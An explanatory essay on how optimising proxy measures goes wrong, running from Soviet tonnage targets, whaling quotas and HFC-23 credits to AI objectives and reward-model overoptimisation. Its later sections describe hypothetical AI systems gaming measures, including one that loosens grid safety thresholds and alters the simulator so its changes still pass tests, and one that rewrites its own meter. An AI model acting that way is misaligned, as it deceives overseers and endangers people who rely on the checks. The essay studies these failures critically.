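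The reply does work against anyone who hopes to avoid the choice by refusing to name a price. The council still has to decide what to do with the million, whether or not it believes in a common scale. Beckerman and Pasek point out that money for protecting nature could also pay for health care or education, which have strong moral claims of their own.

### Does money do better?

A physical total leaves out how much different people value the same thing. A woman caught in a downpour would pay more for an umbrella than a man with three at home, but an energy figure doesn't include that difference. Economists call the most someone would give up for a thing their willingness to pay. They also estimate it for things that aren't sold, such as clean air, by surveying people or studying related purchases.

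Bar-Gill, in *Willingness to Pay*, argues that if we care about people's welfare, willingness to pay matters only as a proxy for what they want or how much good something would do them. Critics object that wealth distorts it. A rich man might pay more to fill his swimming pool than a poor family can pay for drinking water. Fleurbaey and Hammitt, in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?*, write that this bias towards the wealthy is now widely recognised. A money total, like an energy total, also leaves out who gains and who loses. Ferranna, in *From benefit-cost analysis to social welfare*, names this as the chief limitation of conventional cost-benefit analysis.

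The usual fix is to give a poor person's euro more weight, since an extra euro does more for someone who has few. Acland (2025) defends this approach in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*. A common version multiplies each person's gains and losses by (average income / own income)^η, where η sets how quickly the value of a euro falls as income rises. Suppose a project brings a gain worth €3,000 to someone who earns €200,000 and a loss worth €200 to someone who earns €20,000. If η is 1, the poorer person's euros count ten times as much as the richer person's, so the loss counts as €2,000 against a gain of €3,000 and the project passes. If η is 2, the poorer person's euros count a hundred times as much, so the loss counts as €20,000 and the project fails. Evidence about how much income matters to people can help in choosing η, but how much priority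 the poor should have is partly a moral question.

Switching to an energy currency would not remove the bias. At €0.30 per kilowatt-hour, the richer person would give up 10,000 kilowatt-hours for the project and the poorer one would lose the equivalent of about 667, the same fifteen-to-one ratio as in euros. Equal energy incomes would remove the effect of wealth, but so would equal incomes in euros, and in either case Paul would still have nothing left over.

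Money works least well as a measure of value for things that people don't normally sell. In *Conceptions of Value in Environmental Decision-Making*, a summary of themes from a research workshop, O'Neill and Spash (2000) describe a survey in which bird hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to preserve a marsh where ducks breed, but would want $1,044 to accept its loss. These payments were hypothetical, but an experiment with real exchanges found a similar gap for mugs, which people would typically pay $2 to get and wanted $7 to give up. Mugs are too cheap for differences in wealth to explain the gap. An analyst who asks only what the hunters would pay, or only what they would accept, has already taken a position on whether they are entitled to the marsh.

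Offering money can also change what people think they are agreeing to. O'Neill and Spash report a Swiss survey in which 50.8 percent of respondents would accept a waste repository in their community. When the researchers added an offer of compensation, acceptance fell to 24.6 percent, perhaps because the offer looked like a bribe. The economist Jonathan Aldred distinguishes the claim that pricing a thing damages its value from the claim that money can't measure it. The Swiss result is better evidence for the first claim. Beckerman and Pasek report that in some surveys up to half the respondents became very angry when asked what payment they would take for damage to the environment, which gives some support to the second. An average that leaves out the people who refuse to answer covers only those willing to name a price.

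Money is therefore a better single measure than energy for umbrellas and most other things that people of similar means buy and can easily replace. Money is much less reliable for a marsh, or for water in a town with a few very rich residents.

### What a better measure would have to register

Suppose engineers propose a dam that would produce a fixed amount of electricity. An adequate measure of its value would have to be higher if the power went to a hospital instead of lighting empty offices. It would also have to reflect whether the recipients could use the power, and whether it reached a thousand households or one landowner. It would have to be lower if the water covered somebody's ancestral village instead of a field its owner would gladly swap for another. It should not be higher just because the people who wanted the dam were richer than the people who didn't.

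The dam's output in kilowatt-hours is the same in all these cases. Willingness to pay would reflect some of the differences, but it would also rise with the wealth of the dam's supporters. Sen's capabilities come closer to capturing the differences because they describe what people can do with what they get, though they don't cover everything the villagers would lose. They also come without a formula for combining several abilities into one index. Sen called this a serious problem and thought the weights would have to depend partly on each society's conventions about what matters most.

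## What happened when managers were judged by a physical quantity?

Kilowatt-hours are a poor guide to a dam's value even when everyone involved is honest and nobody gains from a high figure. Governments and companies have often rewarded people for a physical quantity, such as tonnes of steel or tonnes of whale, and records show in some detail how those people changed what they did in response.

### Chandeliers by the tonne

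A good part of a Soviet factory manager's income depended on meeting a yearly plan. Nove (1958), in *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*, examined the measures used to set managers' bonuses. For many goods the measure was weight, so factories made them too heavy or too thick.

A square metre of steel sheet one millimetre thick weighs about 7.85 kilograms, so a mill can meet a plan for 1,000 tonnes by rolling about 127,000 square metres of it. If builders would rather have half-millimetre sheet, the mill would have to roll about 255,000 square metres to meet the same plan. The manager therefore prefers thick sheet, and the builders can cover only half as many roofs with the same steel.

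The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1959 that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because planners counted them in tonnes. A more famous example is a cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil* of a factory that had met its plan with a single gigantic nail. People sometimes retell the joke as a real event.

Planners knew about the problem and tried other units. Measuring steel sheet by area gave managers a reason to make it as thin as they could, and measuring furniture by its value in roubles gave them a reason to use expensive materials. Planners also added targets for quality, costs and the range of goods, but managers who couldn't meet them all concentrated on the ones that affected their bonuses most. A reform in 1965 gave more weight to sales and profit, though ministries went on setting output targets.

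A physical target causes less of this trouble when the units are all alike. A factory judged by weight could meet its plan by making heavier chandeliers, but a power station can't change what goes into a kilowatt-hour. An energy target would avoid that problem, although it would give the manager no reason to care what people did with the electricity.

### The ratchet

Soviet planners often based next year's target on this year's output. Suppose a manager earns a bonus of 10 roubles for every tonne above the target, and next year's target equals this year's output. An extra tonne earns him 10 roubles this year but raises next year's target by a tonne, which costs him 10 roubles then. His only gain is getting the money a year early, which is worth about 0.9 roubles if he would want 10 percent more to wait a year.

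This is the ratchet effect, which the American economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1980. In his model, the target rises by a fraction λ of any output above it, and the manager discounts future money at a rate r. If the bonus is b per tonne, an extra tonne is worth only b × r/(r + λ) to him. With r at 10 percent, that is an eleventh of the bonus if λ is 1 and a quarter if λ is 0.3.

A sensible manager therefore hides what his factory can do. The planners could promise never to use his results against him, but he would have little reason to believe them, because once they learn that the factory can make 1,200 tonnes, they will be tempted to ask for 1,200.

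### Half a million whales

Soviet whaling fleets worked under the same ratchet, but responded by killing as many whales as they could. Ivashchenko and Clapham reconstructed this history in *Too Much Is Never Enough* from formerly secret fleet reports and interviews with whalers. Crews that met their target received a bonus of 25 to 60 percent of their salary, and the next target was often whatever they had just caught. A factory manager can save some capacity for next year by working slowly, but a captain who spared a group of whales might find that another fleet had killed them. If he missed his target, he might not have a job next year. He therefore had little reason to worry about future targets, which corresponds to a very high discount rate, r, in Weitzman's formula.

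The Soviet Union had signed the 1946 convention that regulated whaling, so its fleets had to hide much of their catch. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that they killed about 534,000 whales and did not report almost 179,000 of them to the International Whaling Commission (IWC). These are some of the counts:

| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
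| Blue and pygmy blue, Antarctic | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Sperm, North Pacific | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The fleets reported more fin whales than they caught, possibly so that the reported catch would match the amount of oil and meat they produced. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks. Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand closed because too few whales were left.

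According to Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century*, planners treated whaling as a branch of fishing and judged it by gross output, mainly the mass of whales killed. Alfred Berzin, a scientist who sailed with the fleets, thought they used barely 30 percent of what they caught, compared with 90 percent for Japanese whalers. When harpooners killed whales faster than the factory ships could process them, the meat spoiled, and crews stripped off the blubber and pushed the rest back into the sea.

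The fleet reports are good evidence that the targets were to blame. In 1966 the Dalniy Vostok fleet killed 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally, and still missed its target. Its inspectors said that legal whales alone would not have been enough. In 1968 the same fleet received two telegrams at once. In one, a deputy minister called the hunting of undersized whales unacceptable. The other suggested adding 12,000 tonnes to the plan. The inspectors issued strict warnings, the captains tried to avoid nursing mothers, and for three days the fleet caught nothing. By autumn, the inspectors wrote, no fine or reprimand could slow the killing, because the fleet would otherwise miss its target.

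Scientists complained to the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov. When one warned him that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales, Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job."

The targets were only part of the explanation. The country badly needed fats after the Second World War, and internal accounts suggest that the large new fleets made a profit until the end of the 1960s, though at prices the state had set. Whalers in market economies also cheated. Some Japanese crews, who earned more for large whales, killed several and delivered only the biggest.

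The blue whale unit, introduced in 1931, was harmful even when fleets were honest. It counted one blue whale as equal to two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, because each group yielded about the same amount of oil. The unit suited its original purpose of limiting the supply of whale oil, but the IWC then used it to protect whales. A fleet with a limit of 60 units could kill 60 blue whales or 360 sei whales, regardless of which species was closer to extinction. IWC members began discussing separate limits for each species in 1956, but didn't adopt them until 1971 in the North Pacific and 1972 in the Antarctic.

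The main step against the cheating came in 1972, when the IWC put international observers on the ships, 17 years after members first discussed the idea. The very large illegal catches stopped. But Soviet fleets carried Japanese observers, some of whom went along with illegal catches while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Other observers were easy to distract for the half hour or so that whalers needed to cut up a forbidden whale. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the first year with observers aboard.

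### Making a gas in order to destroy it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a small amount of an unwanted gas, HFC-23. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme that paid for emissions cuts in developing countries, counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A plant that destroyed its HFC-23 earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and could sell the credits to buyers in richer countries, who could then emit more themselves. Eco-Business' *Is the Clean Development Mechanism adding to the production of pollutants?* put the cost of destroying the gas at about 22 cents a credit and the price of a credit at up to $16.

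Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22. At a waste ratio of 1.1 percent, it also makes 11 tonnes of HFC-23 and can earn about 129,000 credits by destroying it. At 3 percent, it makes 30 tonnes and can earn 351,000 credits. At $10 a credit, running the plant badly brings in an extra $2.2 million. The plant destroys all the HFC-23 in both cases, so the harm comes from buyers who use the extra 222,000 credits to emit that many tonnes of carbon dioxide.

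The scheme's designers had foreseen this and set two limits. A plant could claim credits only up to a waste ratio of 3 percent or its own lowest yearly ratio from 2000 to 2004, whichever was lower. It could also claim only for as much HCFC-22 as it had made in the year of its highest output in that period.

Plant operators then treated the limits as targets. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) found from the projects' monitoring reports that most plants ran at, or just above, the highest ratio that earned credits, although many of their ratios had varied a lot before. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its yearly limit, shut down in April 2008, and restarted on 1 May, when the new crediting year began. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* counted twelve plants that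 stopped production on reaching the limit.

The strongest evidence comes from two plants that had used up their yearly allowance and for some months could earn nothing from HFC-23. Both produced much less of it during that time, and one got its waste ratio down to 1.1 percent. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) also found that plants made significantly less of the gas when they could not claim credits. Two plants are a small sample, and the panel pointed out that the ratio also depends on how hard a plant is running and the age of its catalyst. But the plant that reached 1.1 percent was producing a normal amount of HCFC-22 at the time.

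Some plants also destroyed HFC-23 without receiving credits for it. A later study by the research institute RFF, described in Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, found that these uncredited reductions nearly cancelled out the excess credits at 12 projects in China and Mexico. If that is right, the scheme as a whole may have done little harm to the climate, even though it rewarded individual plants for making more waste.

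Russian plants could earn credits under a related scheme, Joint Implementation. *Joint Implementation has undermined global climate ambition, study finds* (Davis, 2015) reports that in 2011 the operators of three plants removed the safeguards from their own accounting methods and raised production of HFC-23 and another waste gas, SF₆, to unprecedented levels. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that at a plant in Perm that also makes SF₆ for sale, the waste was 2 percent of the useful product before credits were available and reached 16.9 percent afterwards. It also gives Schneider's estimate that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many.

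An obvious correction was to give credits for less of the waste, and the CDM's experts considered lowering the limit to a ratio of about 1 percent. Calel (2011), replying to Schneider in a paper also titled *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argued that this would miss the underlying problem. Suppose a factory would emit 100 units of gas, or 10 with a filter, and would be worth building only if its owner could sell credits. The regulator announces that it will give no credits to such a factory. If the owner builds it anyway, the regulator has to choose between 100 units of emissions and 10, so it gives the credits after all. The owner expects this and builds the factory, which adds 10 units of emissions. The regulator's announcement fails for the same reason as a Soviet planner's promise not to raise a target.

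Calel thought that any reform had to make the regulator's refusals credible. Failing that, he wrote, it might be better to adopt Schneider's proposal for an international fund that would pay directly for destroying such gases. The European Union and New Zealand barred HFC-23 credits from their own markets. Since 2020 an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has required the countries that joined it to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. This removes the reward for making more of the gas, but compliance must still be checked. Measurements of the air showed that HFC-23 emissions reached a record high in 2018, although China and India had reported large cuts.

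### Energy per yuan

Since 2006, China has set targets for cutting its energy intensity, the energy it uses per unit of economic output (GDP). The first target was a 20 percent cut in five years. Later plans set targets of 16, 15 and 13.5 percent, and from 2011 they also included targets for carbon dioxide per unit of GDP, according to the Center for Global Sustainability (2026). The central government divided the national targets among the provinces, and local officials' careers depended partly on meeting them.

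Officials can lower energy intensity by helping factories waste less, which takes years, or much more quickly by shutting them down. In the second half of 2010, as the first deadline approached, several local governments cut off electricity to industry. One county in Hebei also cut off homes, traffic lights and a hospital. Some factories bought diesel generators and kept running, which contributed to a diesel shortage. China reported a 19.1 percent cut in energy intensity, just short of its target.

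China's power cuts in 2021 had more than one cause. In August, the central planners gave nine provinces their most serious warning about energy intensity, and some of them, including Jiangsu and Guangdong, then rationed electricity to factories. But coal was also scarce and expensive. Because the government limited the price of electricity, many power stations lost money on every kilowatt-hour and generated less. This was the main reason homes in the north-east lost power, and China would probably have had power shortages that autumn even without energy targets.

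A limit on energy use, like a charge per joule, applies equally to solar and coal power, so a province that attracts a factory running entirely on new wind turbines can miss its target without burning any more coal. This was one reason China moved to carbon targets. Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, explains that the five-year plan China published in March 2026 drops the binding target for energy intensity. The plan requires a 17 percent cut in carbon intensity by 2030 but sets no cap on total emissions, even though China had promised in a 2024 policy to control the total as well.

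A carbon-intensity target can be met while emissions rise. If GDP grows by 5 percent a year for five years and carbon intensity falls by 17 percent over that period, emissions rise by about 6 percent (1.05⁵ × 0.83 ≈ 1.06). At 4.5 percent growth, they rise by about 3 percent. These results match the analyst Lauri Myllyvirta's estimate, quoted by Patel, that the plan leaves room for a rise of 3 to 6 percent. The economist Zhang Shuwei, in Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action*, calls this the "dilution effect" of growth. He expects China to rely on it more if growth comes from heavy industry and data centres.

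The government also changed its measure of carbon intensity, which had covered carbon dioxide from energy, to include industrial processes such as making cement. Larsen, a researcher at the London School of Economics, notes that cement emissions had fallen because construction had slumped. Carbon intensity fell by 12.4 percent from 2021 to 2025 on the old definition, far short of the 18 percent target. The official figure on the new definition is 17.7 percent. It is misleading to compare that figure with a target set on the old definition, although counting cement emissions is sensible in itself.

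Larsen defends the weaker targets as a precaution, because China may need to burn more coal if a war interrupts its oil and gas supplies. The ratio can also make things look worse than they are. Patel cites an analysis showing that China's emissions had been flat or falling since March 2024, while the country was missing its intensity target under the old definition.

### A better ratio and a bigger bill

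Data-centre engineers use a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power that goes to its computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean that no power went to cooling, lighting or losses in the electrical supply.

Suppose the computers in a data centre draw 10 megawatts (MW) and everything else draws 3 MW. The total is 13 MW and the PUE is 1.30. The operator saves on cooling by letting the air get warmer, which cuts the power for everything else to 2.2 MW. The fans inside the servers spin faster in the warmer air and draw an extra 1 MW. Because the fans are part of the servers, their power counts as computing, which rises to 11 MW. The PUE improves to 1.20, but the data centre now draws 13.2 MW to do the same work.

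The ratio can also get worse when the operator saves power. Suppose the operator instead switches off 2 MW of the original servers that were doing nothing, which reduces the overhead slightly.

| | Computing (MW) | Overhead (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 1.30 |
| Warmer air | 11 | 2.2 | 13.2 | 1.20 |
| Idle servers off | 8 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 1.35 |

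An operator who wanted the lowest PUE would choose the warmer air, even though it gives the highest electricity bill. Warmer air often does save energy overall, but an operator or an AI system controlling the cooling would need to know total energy use to tell whether it had.

PUE has still been useful. The average fell from about 2.5 in 2007 to about 1.6 by the mid-2010s, according to surveys by the Uptime Institute, an industry body. Many early data centres wasted so much energy on cooling that almost anything that improved the ratio also reduced the bill. The measure became less reliable as the easy savings ran out and operators began to compete over hundredths of a point.

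### Physical targets that worked

In all these cases, somebody could improve the number more easily by doing something the people who set the target did not want. Thick steel was easier to roll than thin, and a whale calf was easier to find than an adult. Most of the harm fell on people whose losses the number did not measure, such as builders short of roofing or a family in Hebei without electricity. Those in charge of the target often had little reason to look closely, because a good figure made them look good too.

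Carbon credits for nitric acid plants avoided most of this. These plants release nitrous oxide, another greenhouse gas, and Davis reports that destroying it was the only one of the six largest project types in Joint Implementation whose credits were generally sound. The small reward is probably part of the reason. Making a tonne of nitric acid typically releases about 7 kilograms of nitrous oxide, equivalent to roughly 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a plant could earn about two credits for destroying it. A tonne of HCFC-22 with a 3 percent waste ratio earned 351. At $10 a credit, that is $20 against $3,510, and the CDM's experts noted that HFC-23 credits could be worth more than the refrigerant itself. The $20 was too little to make nitric acid worth producing for the credits alone. The plants also had little other reason to destroy the gas, so they probably would not have done it without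 the credits.

The American programme against acid rain is a larger success. In 1990 Congress capped the total sulphur dioxide that power stations could emit and let them trade permits under the cap. Instruments in the chimneys measured the gas continuously, and a company without enough permits paid an automatic fine for every excess ton. Emissions from power stations fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010. Cheaper low-sulphur coal, later regulations and cheap natural gas also contributed to the fall. The cap was crude in that a ton emitted upwind of a vulnerable lake used up the same permit as a ton emitted anywhere else.

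But a ton of sulphur dioxide is close to the harm that people wanted to prevent, while a chandelier's weight is a poor measure of what people wanted from it. A power company could not profit by creating extra sulphur and then removing it, because permits depended on what came out of the chimney, not on how much it had cleaned up. The cap was also a constraint, not the purpose of the business. Power companies still had to sell electricity, so they could not simply switch everything off to keep emissions low.

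## What would a powerful AI do with one physical objective?

Unlike the power companies under the sulphur cap, an AI system whose only objective was a physical number would have no other purpose to restrain it. One way to judge such an objective is to work out which plan would score highest and ask whether anybody would want to live with the result. This shows how much people would be relying on something other than the objective to protect them. It is not a forecast, since a sensible owner would stop a system that tried to carry out such a plan.

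### The highest-scoring plans

Suppose the objective is to capture as much energy as possible. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of essays on automated growth, estimates that covering all the world's land with solar panels would generate about 6,000 trillion watts, roughly 300 times what humanity uses now. Wheat turns only about 1 percent of the sunlight it receives into plant matter, while a good panel turns more than 20 percent into electricity. The highest-scoring plan would therefore replace farms, forests and most towns with panels, and use the electricity only to build more panels.

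If the objective is to use as little energy as possible, the best plan is to switch everything off. An obvious fix is to require a set output, such as 1,000 umbrellas a day, and minimise the energy used to make it. The result then depends on whose energy use is metered. Suppose the factory uses 3 GJ a day to make its own steel ribs, and a wasteful supplier would use 5 GJ to make the same ribs. If the factory buys them instead, its metered use falls by 3 GJ a day, but total use rises by 2 GJ. Metering the whole economy would include the supplier's energy, but it would also reward the AI for letting homes go cold, unless warm homes were also a required output.

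An AI that maximizes output per joule could make far too little or far too much, though this objective looks safer because it counts something useful. Suppose three factories can make 100, 80 and 50 umbrellas per gigajoule, and each uses one gigajoule a day. Together they make 230 umbrellas a day, or about 77 per gigajoule. Closing the two worse factories raises the ratio to 100 but leaves 130 people a day without an umbrella. If the AI could instead copy the best factory without limit, the ratio would be 100 at any scale, so a hundred umbrellas and a hundred billion would score the same.

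Ratios also fail to measure quality. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, treat the token, a piece of text three or four characters long, as the physical output of the AI industry. They cite estimates of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per token, depending on the size of the model. A data centre judged on tokens per joule could therefore improve its score up to twentyfold by answering every question with its smallest model, even if the answers got worse. Greater efficiency can also increase total energy use. Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal worth burning in more places. Litowitz and colleagues argue that cheaper tokens are increasing electricity use in the same way, though they don't separate this effect from the other reasons for AI's growth.

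### Land for energy and land for everything else

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective does unlimited harm. In their model, the state of the world is a list of amounts of things people value. More of anything on the list is better, but resources are too limited for people to have more of everything. People give an AI an objective that counts only some of the items, because nobody can write down the whole list. The AI then changes the world step by step, raising its score either until it reaches the highest level resources allow or forever.

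Suppose a country has 10 units of land and uses x for energy and y for food, homes and everything else, so x + y = 10. People value the result at ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, so halving either amount lowers this value by the same amount, about 0.69, however little is left. The AI's objective counts only x, the land used for energy.

| Land for energy (x) | Land for everything else (y) | Value to people |
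|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the AI does what people hoped. The country was short of energy, so moving from (2, 8) to (5, 5) makes everyone better off. Beyond that point, each extra unit of energy is worth less than the land it takes, but the AI's score keeps rising. In the last row, the AI gains less than a hundredth of a unit of energy over the row above, while people lose another 2.3.

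As long as any y remains, the AI can turn a little of it into x and score higher. So if the process settles down, every omitted item must end at its lowest possible level. The harm depends on how low that level is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, whichever items the objective includes, value falls below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing any item far enough, up or down, must make the world either impossible or worse than that level. Second, the omitted items must be able to fall far enough.

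The amount of harm depends on these assumptions. If people valued the land at x + y, the two uses would be perfect substitutes and the AI would do no harm. If they valued it at √x + √y, using all of it for energy would lower the value from 4.24 to 3.16, a limited loss. If the panels stood in a desert that nobody wanted for anything else, x could grow without affecting y. Unlimited harm requires a shared resource and something people can't do without. Large-scale energy production meets both conditions fairly well, since it needs land, metals and water.

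The paper's example is a website that recommends videos. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, and all four compete for users' limited attention. Total value ends up lower than it started if the objective includes only two of these, whichever two they are.

Much of the theory doesn't distinguish between falling short of the best plan and doing harm. An AI that stopped at (3, 7) would have missed the best plan but raised value to 3.04. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore measure harm as a drop below the value people would get if nobody switched the AI on. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline but doesn't cause a catastrophe. They set the low end of the scale at the value of a world arranged without regard to what people want,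 which lacks everything that past generations built. An outcome is more catastrophic the closer it comes to that end. They don't use the worst possible world as the low end, because it would take a malicious AI to produce one, and an energy maximiser would be indifferent to what people want.

### Limiting impact and changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to forbid the AI from changing anything its objective omits. Suppose the country starts with 2 units of land for energy, 6 for everything else and 2 idle. An AI that has to leave the 6 alone can still use the idle land, which raises value from 2.48 to 3.18. But if all 10 units were already in use, it could do nothing. The rule is also hard to write, because it has to cover the items nobody managed to list in the objective.

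The second remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each review, people tell the AI to increase whatever they currently value most per unit of resources. At (2, 8) that is energy, and at (5, 5) the two uses are equally valuable, so they tell it to stop. This works only if the AI wastes nothing, lets people change its instructions, and moves slowly relative to the time between reviews. If the AI converts one unit of land a day and people review it after three days, they stop it at (5, 5). If they review it after a week, they find the country at (9, 1), where value is 2.20, well below the value at the start.

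Combining the remedies works best in theory. If people let the AI trade only the most valuable item against the least valuable one, keep everything else fixed, and repeat the process, they reach the best possible state. But they would have to know at every step how much each item was worth to them, and working that out for millions of goods is most of the problem of planning an economy.

### Overoptimisation in language models

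Language models later produced a similar rise and fall. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, an AI system that learns from human judgements to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested what happens when developers optimize a chatbot too strongly for the reward model's score. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

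In the simplest version, the chatbot wrote n answers to a question and the small model picked the one it scored highest. As n grew, the small model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. The large model's score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d measures how far the chosen answers had moved from the chatbot's usual ones, and α and β are constants. This peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. The researchers fitted the formula to runs with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results with 60,000. Larger versions of the small model had a smaller β, so the large model's score held up for longer.

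Gao and colleagues noted that their curves resemble those in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They acknowledged that their large model was a stand-in, so the experiment can't show how far people's choices differ from what they really want.

The models in this experiment are now very old, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in training methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that real improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons and K is how far the AI may move from its original behaviour. Once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm.

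Because of the logarithm, further improvement takes far more comparisons. Doubling the improvement means quadrupling log M, so someone who started with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. That figure is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 300,000. The theory behind the formula is also very simple and treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other. But the formula closely fitted the results for real language models, explaining at least 97 percent of the variation.

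### Four kinds of failure

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) both summarise. The mildest kind is regressional. Suppose an AI ranks thousands of possible solar sites by a reading whose variation is half real and half random error. If the top-ranked site reads 54 units above average, it will probably deliver only about 27 above. The site is still a good one, and a statistician could have predicted the shortfall.

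Extremal failure happens when optimisation pushes the world outside the range in which the proxy worked. People in countries that use more energy tend to live longer, but no country has used a thousand times as much as today's rich ones. *Embedded Agency* considers this kind of failure harder to anticipate, because a system can change its behaviour sharply as it grows. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in their experiment to it. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

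In causal failure, the proxy and the goal normally rise together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal, as when an official leaves heaters on to make growth look higher. Adversarial failure happens when an agent deliberately manipulates the measure, as an AI would if it rewrote the software in its own meter. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might break down once stronger models could.

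### Large errors and hidden costs

Proxies with the same average error can fail very differently. Suppose the instruments at the solar sites are only slightly inaccurate, but one entry in a thousand has an extra zero. The highest of 10,000 readings will almost certainly be a typing mistake, and the site may be ordinary. Statisticians call errors heavy-tailed when enormous ones are rare but still frequent enough to matter in this way.

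El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the size of these rare errors can decide whether optimising a proxy too hard is useless or harmful. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied the usual safeguard in chatbot training, a penalty for moving far from the original behaviour. If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true value, optimising harder can make people better off without limit. If errors are heavy-tailed, the AI can reach any score while barely changing its behaviour, by producing a few vastly overrated answers slightly more often. This leaves people about as well off as before, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, though one of the tests was ambiguous.

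Light-tailed errors do not prevent harm if the errors are related to what people lose. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case in which large errors occur together with low true value, and true value then falls towards zero faster when the errors have a lighter tail. The land example has a similar relationship. If the AI's score is ln x and people's value is ln x + ln y, the score overstates the value by −ln y, which grows as the other land disappears. This problem could occur even with a perfectly accurate energy meter.

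### How much would people have to specify?

A longer objective could include food, homes and whatever else people think of. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information a fixed objective needs in order to be safe. Their AI judges plans only by their outcomes and is capable enough to find the highest-scoring one. People have to choose the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the AI will be able to reach, so the objective has to identify safe outcomes across a vast range of circumstances. It needs at least the information that identifies one safe outcome, multiplied by roughly the number of safe outcomes people must identify before the AI can probably reach one of them.

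In one thought experiment, an AI maintains the software of an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid's figures look excellent until there is a catastrophic blackout. An AI that wrote random code would be much safer, because nobody would accept its changes.

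The bound depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the AI can reach any particular outcome with a probability of one in a million, and people want to be safe nine times out of ten. The formula then requires about 8.5 million bits, or one megabyte, which is less than a phone uses for a photograph. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing one outcome is safe doesn't help people judge any other, whereas anyone who knows that a blackout is bad for one hospital can guess that it is bad for the next. They extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the number stays huge, but leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

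### Fewer people to say no

Human planners also pursue bad targets, but they need other people to carry them out. A Soviet manager who wanted to cover a wheat field with scrap steel would have needed drivers, who relied on wheat for their bread. Some might have refused, and others would have quietly done something more sensible. These informal corrections are unreliable, and the whaling crews mostly did as their targets required. But human managers will at least interpret a target in different ways, whereas a thousand copies of one AI system may all make the same mistake within an hour.

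The need for workers also limits how extreme a plan can get. Suppose producing energy requires people, and keeping them alive and able to work takes at least 3 of the 10 units of land. Even an AI that cared only about energy would then stop at (7, 3), where value is 3.04, higher than at the start. It would feed people because it needed their work, so once robots could do that work, the objective would give it no reason to keep feeding them.

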